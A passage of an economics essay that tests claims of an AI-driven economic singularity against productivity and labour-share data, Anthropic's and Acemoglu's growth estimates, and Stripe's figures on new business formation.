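Nordhaus used seven tests to judge whether the singularity was near, and concluded that it was not. They included whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital was taking a larger share of income, and whether spending was shifting towards the goods that computing makes cheaper. Five of the seven were negative, including the one on productivity. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but at the rate of recent decades it would take about a century to reach the level he associated with a singularity.

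His data predated ChatGPT, so the results needed rechecking. Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since then, by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But it grew about as fast during the internet boom around 2000, so growth at this rate doesn't show that a singularity has begun. In October 2026 Todd still saw little effect of AI on employment or on the size of the economy.

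Capital's share has continued to rise. Workers received about 54% of the income of American businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947. At the rate it has fallen since 2000, workers' share would still take well over a century to disappear, and much of the decline happened before AI could do many people's jobs.

Computers took decades to raise productivity, as More noted in 1998, so weak productivity figures are poor evidence against a transformation in its early stages. They do count against the claim that the economy had already entered a singularity in January 2026.

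Clark told the IMF that one of Anthropic's internal models projected US output of $44 trillion by 2030, compared with a little over $30 trillion now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) also reports the figure. The projection depends on continued technical progress, and Clark admitted that it sounded extravagant. It implies growth of about 10% a year for four years, which is several times the usual rate but only half of Nordhaus's threshold. China grew at about that pace for three decades, though by adopting technology that other countries already had.

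At the opposite extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work tasks exposed to AI (about 20%), the share of those that firms would find profitable to automate within a decade (about 23%), and the resulting cut in costs (about 14%). All three numbers came from studies of much weaker AI than the models of 2026. But even if firms automated every exposed task, the total would be less than 3%. To reach Clark's figure, AI would have to do far more kinds of work or, as Clark expects, produce discoveries that create new industries. Acemoglu's calculation left out such discoveries.

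### Stripe's new firms

Stripe's evidence for the Singularity is a surge in new companies and in how fast they grow. The company told Kahn that several of its measures had jumped in January and stayed high:

- The number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for incorporating in Delaware, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, the largest increase it had ever seen.
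- The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

These changes are large, and they are better evidence than a benchmark score because they involve businesses with real customers. But Stripe has data only on the businesses that choose to use it. Stripe acknowledged in its letter that innovative firms are more likely to do so, and gave this as one reason its customers grow faster than the economy.

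Doubling at Atlas is compatible with anything from no growth to about 14% growth in the number of new Delaware companies. The letter put Atlas at just over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. Suppose that 25 of every 100 new Delaware companies now come through Atlas, twice the number a year ago. If all the extra founders would have incorporated some other way without Atlas, the total has not changed. If none of them would have, the total has risen from 87.5 to 100.

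Kahn cites the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found in nationwide Census Bureau data that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed about flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents letting one person do work that used to require employees. That is plausible, and it would be a real change in how people run businesses.

An increase in new businesses would not yet change output much. Most American businesses have no employees, and those businesses together account for only a few percent of sales. If there are 20% more of them and the new ones sell as much as the old, total sales rise by less than 1%. Some founders may also have lost a job or failed to find one, in which case the increase is partly a sign of trouble. Applications to start a business also rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, without any lasting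 explosion in economic growth.

The fastest growth reported in Stripe's letter was at OpenRouter, where customers' token use had risen by 9% a week since the start of the year. At that rate, use would double every eight weeks and grow nearly 90-fold in a year. This shows how quickly people are adopting AI through one young company, but the value of what businesses make with the tokens they buy could grow much more slowly.

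The Collisons also invited their investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size, but gave no date. Reaching that size would take 78 years at 3% growth a year, or less than 13 at the 20% that Nordhaus had in mind.
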